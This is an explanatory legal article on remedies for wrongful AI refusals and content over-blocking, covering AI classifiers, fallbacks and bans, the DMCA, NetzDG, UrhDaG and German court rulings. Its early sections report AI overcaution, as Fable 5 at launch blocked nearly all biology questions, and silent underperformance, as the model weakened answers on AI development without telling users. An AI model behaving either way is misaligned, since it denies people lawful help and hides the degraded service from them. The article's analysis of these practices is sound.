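# Legal remedies for wrongful refusal and over-blocking by AI systems

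## What wrongful refusal and over-blocking are

Online services largely use automated systems to control what their users may post, ask and do, and those systems sometimes stop people who have broken no rule. A *wrongful refusal* is an AI system's failure to help with a request that is lawful and within the service's own rules. *Over-blocking* is the removal or restriction of material or accounts that break neither the law nor the service's rules. Social media companies have made such errors for years, and legislatures and courts have developed some remedies for the people affected. AI deployers (companies that offer an AI system to users, whether or not they built the model) now make these errors too, but their users' remedies are much less settled.

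In the late summer of 2025, a teacher specialising in dermatology posted an Instagram video of someone peeling the skin on their hand, with a Portuguese caption about infection risk and hashtags for nursing. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed it as violent and graphic content. The teacher appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. According to the Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026), Meta reviewed the video again after the Board selected the case, found that it showed surface flesh but no organs, bone or muscle, and restored it. In the same batch of cases, Meta also restored a video from Mexico City that warned people against pouring water on burn victims.

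The second case is a refusal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Someone who asked about a lab result or a symptom could have the question diverted to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, announced a correction that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

The third concerns accounts. On June 5, 2026, some people lost access to OpenAI's services, and OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that it had "incorrectly suspended" them. It restored access and then had to sort out the effects on subscriptions and prepaid credits. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) lists the incident as lasting two hours and 42 minutes.

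Meta and OpenAI had made mistakes by their own standards. Anthropic knew that its filter would catch legitimate users and launched it anyway, so it had not made a mistake by its own standards, or not in the same way. Both kinds of case count as errors under the definitions above, but the definitions are weak because the company writes the rules that form half of the test. Anthropic still diverts professional work in virology and toxicology, much of it lawful. If a company writes such a restriction into its rules, the refusal is no longer wrongful in this sense, and a user who objects has to challenge the rule itself.

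### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a harmless item that a filter treats as harmful, like the dermatology video. A *false negative* is a harmful item that it lets through. Most filters score each item for how likely it is to be harmful and block everything above a cut-off. No cut-off avoids both errors, because the scores of harmless and harmful items overlap. For example, a student and a poisoner may ask how a toxin works in the same words. Lowering the cut-off blocks more harmful items, but also more harmless ones.

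Suppose, for example, that a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a low cut-off, the filter catches 950 of the harmful requests but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,990. If the company raises the cut-off, the filter blocks only 999 harmless requests but catches only 800 harmful ones. Nearly 9,000 more harmless requests are answered, and 150 more harmful ones get through. Under the low cut-off, more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter blocks only one harmless request in a hundred, because harmful requests are so rare.

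Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the same trade-off when the company loosened its moderation in January 2025. He said that if Meta required more confidence before removing content, it would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts (quoted in Truth on the Market, 2025).

A filter that distinguishes harmful from benign requests more accurately can reduce both kinds of error at once, and Anthropic's August correction was partly an improvement of this kind. The company rewrote the rules its filter learns from, added detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained the filter. It then checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either a cure or a weapon. That assurance is less precise than the 85% figure for benign requests. Anthropic also kept what it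 calls a safety margin, so the filter still blocks some requests that are very likely benign.

Where a company sets the cut-off depends on which errors cost it something. Take a request with a one in 10,000 chance of leading to harm for which the company would owe $1 million. Answering costs the company $100 on average. The answer may be worth $500 to the user, but the company earns a few cents from it and owes nothing if it refuses. So it refuses, and everyone taken together is about $400 worse off. A company that pays only for what it lets through will tend to block too much for this reason, though lost customers and bad publicity pull the other way. Anthropic's own explanation for its broad filter was the possibility of a catastrophe, and it did not mention liability. Nor does a large number of blocked harmless requests prove that a company has blocked too much: if the harm is grave enough,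 a wide margin may be worth its price. The distortion arises when the users' losses do not enter the company's calculation at all. (How a court or legislature might put them there, and what that would do to the cut-off, is a matter of some simple algebra.)

### The four points of refusal

An AI service can turn a user away at four different points, whereas on a social network the usual question is whether a post stays up. The evidence the user has of what happened differs greatly between the four points.

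The model itself may decline a request because its developer trained it to. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes training with a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and with human reviewers who reinforce safer answers. OpenAI also trains models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a trained refusal has the same format as any other answer. This makes it the hardest of the four to count or document.

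A *safety classifier* is a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. When one of Anthropic's classifiers cuts off a response, the developer's software receives a marker, a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on its Opus 5 and 5.5 models also read files, web search results and stored memory, so material the user didn't write can trigger a block. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, a run of biology or cybersecurity requests that looked risky could lead the company to temporarily check everything sent from the user's account, on any subject. OpenAI says a warning of this kind does not mean it has found a breach of its rules.

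The third point is *fallback*, in which the service passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how suspicious traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was sent to the older GPT-5.2, and acknowledges that the system might occasionally flag legitimate work. It is debatable whether fallback counts as a refusal, since the user still gets an answer, perhaps a perfectly good one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

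It matters whether users know that a system has refused a request or weakened its answer. On its help page, Anthropic promises a notice and a label naming the model that answered. But Fortune (2026) reported that, at Fable 5's launch, a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable would weaken its answers to requests about building advanced AI without telling users. A user could pay for the stronger service, receive a deliberately worse one and see no reason to complain, because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic lists the same subject among the visible fallbacks for Opus 5.5, a later model.

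The last form is the account ban, which blocks the person and all their future requests. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. That rate is weak evidence of how many bans were wrong, because most banned users never appealed and the total may include many throwaway accounts. Anthropic bans people for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms or opening an account in a country it does not serve.

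The harm a ban causes depends on what else the user needs the account for. In November 2026 Google disabled the account of a developer who was trying to verify their identity for Antigravity, the company's AI coding tool. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, explains that other developers were alarmed because losing a Google account can mean losing email, photos and the means of resetting every other password, whereas losing access to a rival's coding tool is an inconvenience. Google said its anti-hijacking systems had suspended the account by mistake and that the suspension was unrelated to AI use. It added that users who misuse its AI products normally lose access only to the product concerned, after a warning.

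### Why free speech rights are seldom enough

People whom a company has silenced often begin by claiming a violation of their right to free speech. In the United States this argument usually fails immediately because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019, text on FindLaw). Two producers had made a film critical of the private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels. The nonprofit broadcast the film but later suspended them, and they sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the nonprofit was not a state actor, even though the city had chosen it and the state regulated it heavily. A private body becomes a state actor only in narrow circumstances, such as when it exercises a power that has traditionally belonged to the state alone.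 Giving people a place to speak does not meet that test, and the majority noted that private businesses do it too, such as grocery stores with bulletin boards and comedy clubs with open-mic nights.

The First Amendment may help the company. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) summarises *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which views to convey as the platform's own expression. A law that overrides those choices is therefore open to constitutional challenge. The protection has limits. The Court thought it might cover Facebook's curated feed but might not cover its delivery of private messages.

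A user therefore needs another legal basis, and the *Halleck* majority named two when it noted that the nonprofit might still be liable under state law or a contract. Some statutes impose duties directly on a service. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms, although Anthropic regards only some features of its Claude.ai service as covered. A contract may help a subscriber who has paid for access and not received it, depending on the terms. Competition law can apply if a dominant company shuts out a customer or rival without good reason, and discrimination law applies if a service turns people away on grounds such as race or religion. Each of these covers only some refusals. For example, a person whose medical question was misread by a classifier will get little help from competition law. German courts let constitutional rights influence how they interpret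 private contracts, but the user still sues on the contract.

Even when a user has a plausible claim, a statute may protect the provider. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media*, Section 230 of the US Communications Act shields online services from liability for publishing other people's content and, in some instances, for restricting access to it.

### Procedure, money and restoration

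A successful challenge to a wrongful block can lead to different remedies. The most modest is procedural, and consists of a *statement of reasons* (a notice of what the service restricted, on what ground, and how to contest it), a chance to reply, and a review by someone who did not make the first decision. Procedure is easy to promise, but its value depends on how the company carries it out. In the Oversight Board's *Protect Speech During Awareness-Raising Events*, two Instagram users had posted about eating disorders to help others. Human reviewers found violations, in one case after seeing a single image from a longer series. Both users appealed. One reviewer then judged the posts acceptable, a second could not finish because the material failed to load in Meta's internal software, and Meta enforced the original removals. The appeals did nothing for the users until the Board took up the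 cases.

AI services offer weaker procedures for contesting a block. A ChatGPT user can press a thumbs-down button, but OpenAI warns that this will not immediately lift checks on the account. It directs people whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to its support staff. The developer Google banned regained access within a day, helped by a post that millions of people saw and a reply from a Google DeepMind employee. Sharma points out that most people in that position have only the appeal form.

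A monetary remedy can be a refund, a credit or damages for a loss such as a missed deadline. The sum at stake in a single refusal is usually tiny, though the user may be paying for the refusal itself. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5 stop before any answer appears, including those stopped on biology grounds. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same stage. If another model then answers, that answer costs extra, minus a credit for part of the cost of starting again.

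Restoration means putting a removed post or a banned account back, and a legal right to it is called a *put-back right*. It suits social media because the removed post still exists on a server and the company need only make it visible again, although a post about last week's news may have lost its audience by then. A banned AI user can likewise get an account back. When an AI system refuses a question, there is no stored answer to restore, so the nearest equivalent is an order that the service answer the question now or stop blocking questions like it.

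## Statutes that order removed material to be restored

Legislatures have tried several ways to get wrongly removed material back online. US copyright law has had a notice and counter-notice procedure since 1998. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 set deadlines for removal, but lawmakers did not add a review procedure until four years later. The German copyright act of 2021, which implements Article 17 of an EU directive, tries to stop filters from blocking lawful uploads in the first place. Many disputes end before anyone has established who was right, so it matters a great deal whether the material is online in the meantime and who has to act to change that.

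### Notice and counter-notice in US copyright law

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a company that hosts users' material from damages for the users' copyright infringements, provided it removes material quickly when a copyright owner complains. The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure in five steps.

The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the offending copy. The sender also states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorised the use. No judge reviews the notice, and the sender does not need a registered copyright. The host then removes the material and tells the user. It must act "expeditiously", but the statute sets no fixed deadline.

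A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice asking for the material back. The user declares under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the host removed the material through mistake or misidentification, gives a name, address and telephone number, and agrees to be sued in a US federal court. The claimant receives a copy, so an anonymous critic has to reveal their identity to the person they criticised. The claimant's sworn statement is narrower, because under the text of section 512 in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, the penalty of perjury covers the statement that the sender acts for the owner of the right but not the statement that the user infringed it.

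The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after it receives the counter-notice, unless the claimant tells it about a lawsuit against the user. In that case, the material stays down and a court decides. If the user never sends a counter-notice, the material stays down permanently. The host never has to decide who is right, which makes the procedure cheap to run on a large scale.

In 2025, YouTube uploaders sent about 267,000 counter-notices, contesting 9.9% of the removals that claimants had requested through the site's public web form, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Far more claims go through Content ID, a private system that automatically matches uploads against files supplied by a few thousand approved rightholders. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of its 2.5 billion claims, or about one in 200, and won 67% of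 those disputes. 10,698 claims reached the stage at which YouTube reinstates the video and the rightholder has to go to court, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

When claimants have to sue, they nearly always give up. A federal lawsuit over a holiday video can easily cost more than the video is worth, so this does not mean that 99% of those claims were bad. The low rate of disputes is just as hard to interpret, because some uploaders know they copied something, while others don't understand the form or are afraid of being sued.

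A claimant who wants a video to stay down may be able to file a small claim instead of a full lawsuit. YouTube's *Respond to a counter notification* lists a claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal for copyright disputes worth up to $30,000, as acceptable evidence of legal action. YouTube keeps the video offline while the case is pending.

### How far the duty to restore reaches

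Section 512(g) of the DMCA encourages hosts to restore material after a valid counter-notice but does not give users a full right to have it restored, although the Copyright Office tells the public that a host "must" do so. The section gives the host immunity from the user's claims over a removal made in good faith, and the host loses that immunity if it ignores a counter-notice. The user then still needs some other claim, usually under a contract that the host has written. The law professor Goldman (2026) notes in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that services are not legally compelled to honour counter-notices. The immunity may give little extra protection to a host whose terms already exclude liability for removals.

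It also covers only material that a host stores for a user and removes in response to a notice. According to the Copyright Office, a host that removes something on its own initiative because it looks obviously infringing can keep its protection without telling the user. The restoration condition does not apply to search engine links either. This is a large gap, because Google Search received more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, although many concerned pages that Google had never indexed. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that Google has removed thousands of articles from its search results after spurious requests. The articles may still be on the publishers' sites, but fewer people will find them there.

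### The price of a false notice

In October 2026 the company Media Nov Records told YouTube that it owned Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a public-domain Bulgarian folk song from the 19th century. Media Nov posts large numbers of AI-generated videos on YouTube and sells a tool that files copyright complaints automatically. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube removed the video, put a strike on Shokin's channel and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media. The company said the video had earned no revenue and received no views, though it had 125,000 views. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) adds that Shokin made the 50-second recording during the pandemic.

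Under section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the resulting damages, costs and lawyers' fees. The same rule applies to a user who lies in a counter-notice. But courts have read section 512(f) so narrowly that it rarely helps the person whose material was removed.

The leading case, the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), began in February 2007, when Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second video of her two small children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant in Universal Music's legal department, who searched YouTube for Prince's songs every day, put the video on a list of more than 200, and YouTube took it down. Lenz's first counter-notice failed because it lacked a proper declaration under penalty of perjury. She found lawyers who would work for free and sent a second one, and YouTube restored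 the video in mid-July, about six weeks after telling her of the removal. She then sued Universal under section 512(f).

Lenz relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. The appeals court agreed that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. An owner who doesn't is liable, and the victim can recover nominal damages without proving a financial loss. But the court also held that if the owner sincerely believed a use was not fair, judges could not dispute that belief "even if we would have reached the opposite conclusion". It left a jury to decide whether Universal had formed such a belief. One judge dissented on this point, arguing that Universal had admittedly never considered fair use, so it had no basis for the belief it professed, and Lenz should have won without a trial.

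A case from Waltham, Massachusetts, shows how little thought the majority's test requires. Channel 781, a local news outlet, had posted clips of city government meetings, taken from recordings by the city's public access station. The station sent YouTube notices against 15 of the clips, and YouTube removed them and temporarily deactivated the outlet's account. Before sending the notices, a station staff member had read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use, and decided that clips without editing or commentary did not qualify. In August 2026 a federal court held that this was enough, even if the analysis was poor, and that a wish to censor the outlet would have made no difference. Goldman, in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, had predicted such an outcome after *Lenz*, saying that senders need only testify that they considered fair use and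 decided it probably didn't apply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents Channel 781, will appeal, according to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026).

Someone in Shokin's position may face another obstacle. Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, describes a ruling that section 512(f) covers false claims of infringement but not false claims of ownership. On that reading, a company that claims somebody else's recording as its own would not be liable under the provision. It might still have committed perjury, since the notice includes a sworn statement of authority, but Goldman says prosecutors have never brought such a case. Another court held in September 2026 that section 512(f) allows a victim to obtain only damages, not an order against the sender. One of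 the few recent wins under the provision went to a copyright owner, against a seller who had sworn in a counter-notice that an advertisement for bootlegged books was lawful.

There is an argument for leaving the standard where it is. The Copyright Office thought in 2020 that even *Lenz* went too far, because the court would also have punished senders who deliberately avoided learning that a use was lawful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Copyright Office Says Courts Have Construed DMCA Too Favorably for Online Providers* (2020) reports that the Office feared a lower standard of knowledge would deter honest people from sending notices and from asking for their material back. The concern about people asking for their material back deserves some weight, because the leniency that protects Universal also protects a user without a lawyer who misjudges fair use in a counter-notice. But a company that sends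 hundreds of notices benefits from that leniency each time, and it usually has lawyers who could review the doubtful ones.

### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) dealt with criminal content such as incitement to hatred and defamation. It took full effect in January 2018, and its main duties applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. Holznagel, a judge who had helped draft the Act at the justice ministry, gives a friendly but informed account of it in *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home*.

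Anyone could complain about a post. The network then had to examine the post without delay and remove it within 24 hours if it was obviously illegal, or generally within seven days if it was illegal but not obviously so. The network could take longer if the post's legality depended on facts, such as whether an accusation was true, and could ask the author for a comment. It could also refer a difficult case to a recognised self-regulation body and accept that body's decision. It had to give the complainant and the author the reasons for the decision.

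If the network removed a lawful post, the original Act gave the author no way to get it back. The post stayed offline unless the network relented or the author won in court. A network that failed to maintain a proper complaints procedure risked a fine of up to €5 million, which the general law on regulatory offences raised to €50 million for companies. The Act had no fine for removing too much, so networks had a financial incentive to remove posts rather than leave them up.

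But the incentive was weaker than the size of the fines suggests. Holznagel points out that only a systematic failure to remove illegal posts could lead to a fine, so a network could wrongly leave up an individual post without being fined. When Holznagel wrote in 2023, the authorities had not yet fined any network for such a systematic failure, although a case against Twitter was pending. They had fined Facebook for making its complaints form too hard to find.

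Peukert (2018), in *Put it back*, proposed a bill to even out the incentives. Users would have had ten weeks to complain about a removal, giving their full name and an address for serving legal papers. If the network had removed the post under the Act's deadlines, it would have had to either restore it immediately or refer the dispute to a self-regulation body and accept the result. Because the existing fines applied to the complaints procedure, they would also have covered networks that offered no proper way to contest a removal.

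Peukert based part of the argument on an April 2018 decision by the Federal Constitutional Court about football stadium bans. The court reasoned that clubs which open their grounds to the general public take on a special responsibility, because a ban affects a person's ability to take part in social life. Peukert thought this applied more strongly to a large social network, where exclusion also affects freedom of expression. Parliament did not adopt the bill.

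Three years later, the Bundestag did adopt a right to have decisions reviewed, in its *Act amending the Network Enforcement Act* (2021). Under the new section 3b, a user had two weeks from learning of a decision to request a review and give reasons. If a network was inclined to change its decision, it had to let the other side comment. It also had to keep both parties' identities secret, unlike a US host that forwards a counter-notice. Someone who had not taken part in the original decision then had to review it without delay and give reasons specific to the case. The person who had complained about a post could also request a review, so the procedure could lead to more removals as well as fewer. *October entry into force for NetzDG appeal procedure* (Etteldorf, 2021) gives 1 October 2021 as the procedure's starting date for social networks.

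Section 3b also covered removals that did not follow a complaint about illegal content, such as those a network made under its own rules, but in those cases it let the person who had made the decision review it. Networks did not have to review hopeless appeals over spam. The amendment also allowed for independent arbitration, but participation was voluntary and the arbitrators' proposals were not binding. Section 3b did not specify when a network had to restore a post. By then the Federal Court of Justice had opened a separate route through contract law in its Facebook rulings of July 2021.

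According to Holznagel, major platforms successfully challenged Section 3b in court under the EU's country-of-origin principle, which broadly leaves the regulation of an online service to the member state where it is established. The section nonetheless became a model for the appeals system in the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act became fully applicable in February 2024, and an accompanying German law repealed most of NetzDG that May.

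### Whether the Act caused over-blocking

Critics predicted in 2017 that networks would delete lawful posts as a precaution. Holznagel calls this fear unfounded, citing the reports that the Act required networks to publish every six months. Users complained about millions of posts, and the networks removed on average about 10 to 20% of them, mostly within 24 hours. The share would have been far higher if the networks had deleted every post that users complained about.

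The reports rule out indiscriminate deletion, but they cannot measure over-blocking because they count removals without checking whether they were correct. Suppose a network receives complaints about 1,000 posts and removes 150. This low removal rate is possible whether 200 of the posts were illegal, in which case every removal may have been correct, or only 50 were, in which case at least 100 of the removed posts were lawful.

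Networks' own rules make it harder to count the lawful posts removed because of the Act. A network could remove a post for breaking its rules without deciding whether the post was criminal. A network that tightened its rules because of the Act would then have removed more lawful posts, but with a valid contractual reason. The 2021 amendment tried to make this visible by requiring networks to report whether they checked the law or their own rules first, and which check had led to each removal.

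The Future of Free Speech, the research group that published Holznagel's chapter, used a more direct method in *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). It collected comments from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, identified those that later disappeared, and had legal experts assess their legality. In the German samples, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were lawful.

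These figures count every deleted lawful comment as wrongly deleted, including comments that broke the platforms' own rules and so fall outside over-blocking as defined here. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the platform, the page owner or the author deleted a comment. The comparison between countries is more useful, because NetzDG did not apply in Sweden or France. In Sweden 94.6% of deleted comments were lawful on both platforms, and in France 92.1% were lawful on Facebook and 87.5% on YouTube. Most comments deleted from these sites are evidently lawful with or without such an Act. NetzDG might explain some of the difference between Germany and the other two countries, but so might the topics people were arguing about that month.

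Estimating the Act's own effect would require comparing legally checked removals from before and after 2018, which neither approach does. Holznagel's figures make mass over-blocking in response to complaints unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller effect or one that worked through the house rules.

### Article 17 and the German copyright act

Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, platforms that organise and promote large amounts of users' uploads are liable for infringing ones unless they make best efforts to license the works, block those that rightholders have identified, and keep removed copies from returning. For a large platform this means automatic filters that block posts before they appear. The same article forbids platforms to prevent lawful uploads, such as quotations and parodies, and requires a complaints procedure. The duties to block infringing uploads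 and allow lawful ones conflict because a filter can recognise a song but cannot reliably recognise a parody of it.

Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the core of these rules as a violation of freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, decided in April 2022, the Court agreed that filtering uploads restricts that freedom but upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards. The Court held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms do not have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to establish that it is illegal. A right to complain afterwards supplements these limits but cannot replace them.

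Germany already had a similar law, the act on the copyright liability of platforms (UrhDaG), which came into force on 1 August 2021. *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* (Brieske and Peukert, 2022) explains how the act sorts uploads. The platform blocks an upload that consists only of material a rightholder has registered with it, or that contains half or more of a registered work. Images are an exception, since a user may include them whole. An upload that combines less than half of a registered work with other content can be presumed lawful if the borrowed part is minor or the user has flagged it.

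A use is minor if it earns the uploader little or nothing and stays within fixed limits: 15 seconds of film or video, 15 seconds of audio, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes of a picture. Uploads with minor uses go online automatically. If a use exceeds these limits but includes less than half of the work, the platform must tell the user about the match during the upload and let them flag the use as legally permitted. The upload stays blocked unless the user flags it.

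The platform then informs the rightholder, who can complain. An impartial human being has to decide within a week, and the upload stays up until then. If the rightholder does nothing, it stays up indefinitely. Lenz's video makes a good test case. The song plays for longer than 15 seconds, so the use is not minor, but 29 seconds is much less than half of the song, and the rest of the video is her own. Under the German rules she could have flagged it when the filter found the match, and Universal would have had to make its case against a video that was already online. (Whether German law would in the end have permitted the use is a separate question.)

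Rightholders have one way of reversing this order. A "trustworthy" rightholder, after a human review, can declare that an upload is not lawful after all and substantially harms the commercial exploitation of the work. The platform must then block the upload immediately and keep it blocked until it has decided the complaint. Lawmakers intended this "red button" for things like live sport and new films, which can lose most of their value in a few days. The European Commission had suggested something similar in its guidance on Article 17. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, objected that a rightholder's mere assertion of serious economic harm could not justify blocking in advance an upload that was not manifestly infringing. German law tries to discourage abuse by requiring platforms to exclude, for an appropriate period, anyone who repeatedly misuses the red button or the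 flag.

Brieske and Peukert checked whether platforms were fulfilling six duties in the new act. Between July and November 2021, they saved 514 documents, including terms, copyright guidelines and complaint forms, from YouTube, Rumble, TikTok, Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, SoundCloud and Pinterest, and checked them in four rounds. No platform fulfilled all six duties. Facebook came closest, with two fulfilled and four partly fulfilled. Twitter fulfilled one, and they found nothing on the other five. All eight platforms had complaints procedures, but these had existed before the act. Brieske and Peukert found no clear way on any of the platforms to flag an upload as lawful in advance, which is how the act is supposed to protect anything longer than 15 seconds.

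Most of the few changes helped rightholders instead, as TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram introduced or expanded tools for finding or blocking copies. The study relied on what the platforms published and did not upload test videos, so it may have missed flags that the help pages don't mention. It also ended five months before the Court of Justice ruled, when a global company had some reason to wait, so it provides little evidence of what platforms do today.

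The paper attributes the pattern to unequal liability, which is harder to explain by timing. A platform that filters too little owes damages to rightholders, while one that wrongly blocks lawful uploads faces at most a request for a court order under the act. Only user associations can make that request, and only if the platform wrongly blocks uploads repeatedly. Brieske and Peukert doubted that general tort law could fill the gap for individual users, and feared that the act would be a "toothless tiger" for them. The platforms behaved much as they would have if they complied only where non-compliance was expensive.

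### Who bears the loss during a dispute

| Law | The material during the dispute | If nobody acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA, section 512(g) | Offline for 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice, longer if the claimant sues | Without a counter-notice it stays offline; without a lawsuit it returns | A court, if the claimant sues |
| NetzDG, original version | Offline once the network removes it | It stays offline | The network |
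| NetzDG with section 3b | Offline until a review succeeds | It stays offline | The network, usually through a new reviewer |
| UrhDaG, minor or flagged use | Online, unless a trustworthy rightholder presses the red button | It stays online | A human reviewer for the platform, within a week |

The DMCA and NetzDG put the loss on the user, though the DMCA limits how long it lasts for those who send a counter-notice. UrhDaG puts it on the rightholder for uploads that look lawful. The best argument for UrhDaG's approach is that a short clip in a home video seldom replaces a sale, so the rightholder loses little by waiting a week. The argument is weaker for longer or more recent clips, which the 50% limit and the red button address. But speech can also lose its value with delay. Two weeks offline hardly hurt a video of dancing children, but a clip of a council meeting may be useless once the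 council has voted. Broadcasters can use the red button when time is short, but none of these laws gives users an equivalent way to speed up restoration.

These statutes also don't reliably compensate users for the time their lawful material is offline. In the United States, a user whose lawful video was offline for two weeks must prove that the claimant knowingly misrepresented the facts to get compensation. In Germany, a rightholder who wrongly uses the "red button" to block an upload once faces no penalty under the act's misuse rule, which requires repeated abuse.

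The DMCA and UrhDaG procedures also depend on there being a copyright claimant, because they let an upload stand if the copyright owner neither sues nor complains. When a platform's own classifier removes a post under the platform's own rules, there is no such claimant, and the user can only ask the company that made the mistake to correct it. Of these procedures, only Section 3b covered such removals in general, and it allowed the person who had made the decision to review it.

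## German court claims to restore posts and accounts

When a platform removes a post under its own rules, a German user can sue on the ordinary contract formed at sign-up, which obliges the platform to provide its service. Removing a post without a valid ground breaches that contract. Sections 280 and 249 of the German Civil Code then require the platform to restore the situation that would exist without the breach, which means putting the post back.

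No legislature created the right to have posts and accounts restored. After NetzDG took effect, more and more Facebook users contested deletions and blocked profiles, according to Härting's *Facebook* (2021), an editorial in a German business law journal. Their lawsuits depended on what counts as a valid ground for removal, which is partly a question of constitutional law.

### How constitutional rights reach a private contract

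Constitutional rights in Germany primarily bind the state, and a private company has constitutional rights of its own. But since 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court has required civil courts to respect these rights when applying broadly worded provisions of private law. Lawyers call this the indirect horizontal effect of fundamental rights. The 1958 case concerned Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official who had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The production company sued, and a civil court ruled the call unlawful. The Constitutional Court overturned that decision because of the importance of free expression.

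Section 307 of the Civil Code is one of these broadly worded provisions. It allows a court to strike out a clause in a company's standard terms if the clause unreasonably disadvantages the other party, contrary to good faith. In this *review of standard terms*, what is "unreasonable" depends on both sides' constitutional rights, which is how free speech becomes relevant to a dispute about a deleted post.

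The 2018 stadium ban decision, which Peukert had used to argue for a statutory put-back right, shows what this can require of a private organisation. In 2006 a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich supporter attended a match in Duisburg that ended in a fight between rival fans. Police detained about 50 people, including him, to identify them. The Duisburg club banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. Prosecutors dropped the case against him as minor, but the club kept the ban without hearing him.

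Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018), private parties may generally choose whom they deal with, but a club that opens its grounds to the general public needs a factual reason to exclude anyone. The club must also make reasonable efforts to establish the facts, in principle hear the person before imposing the ban, and give reasons on request so that the person can go to court.

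The supporter still lost because the Court accepted that the ban had a factual reason. A club does not have to prove a crime, only facts that justify concern about future trouble.

The Court had a chance to apply these principles to Facebook in May 2019. On its Facebook page, the far-right party Der III. Weg had shared an article contrasting neglected Germans in a district of Zwickau with asylum seekers who, according to the article, sometimes showed their gratitude through violence and crime. Facebook classified the article as hate speech, made it less visible and stopped the party from posting for 30 days. When the party objected, Facebook disabled its profile. The lower courts refused to intervene.

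The Federal Constitutional Court (2019) ordered Facebook to restore the party's access until the European elections, which were days away. The court compared the harm from two possible mistakes, without deciding whether Facebook had been entitled to disable the profile. If it refused the order and the party later won, the party would have lost an essential means of campaigning on a network with more than 30 million monthly users in Germany. If it granted the order and Facebook later won, Facebook would have briefly hosted the page without having to. The court found that the first harm clearly outweighed the second, at least until the vote.

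This reasoning helps anyone who needs a post or account restored by a certain date. It is weak precedent on the underlying right, because the Court expressly said that neither it nor the civil courts had settled how far equality requirements bind social networks.

### The Facebook rulings of July 2021

Germany's higher regional courts disagreed about how much speech a platform had to tolerate. *Deplatforming auf Grund von Nutzungsregeln der Anbieter von Social Media-Plattformen* (2022), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), compares three of their decisions. In March 2019 the Berlin court upheld a user's claim to have a YouTube video restored because the video had not broken YouTube's guidelines. It added that a platform must not remove any permissible expression of opinion. In August 2020 the Nuremberg court held that a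 network may require users to moderate their language so that coarse language does not drive others away. The Dresden court upheld a platform's terms that month, partly because they relied on objective criteria and graduated penalties.

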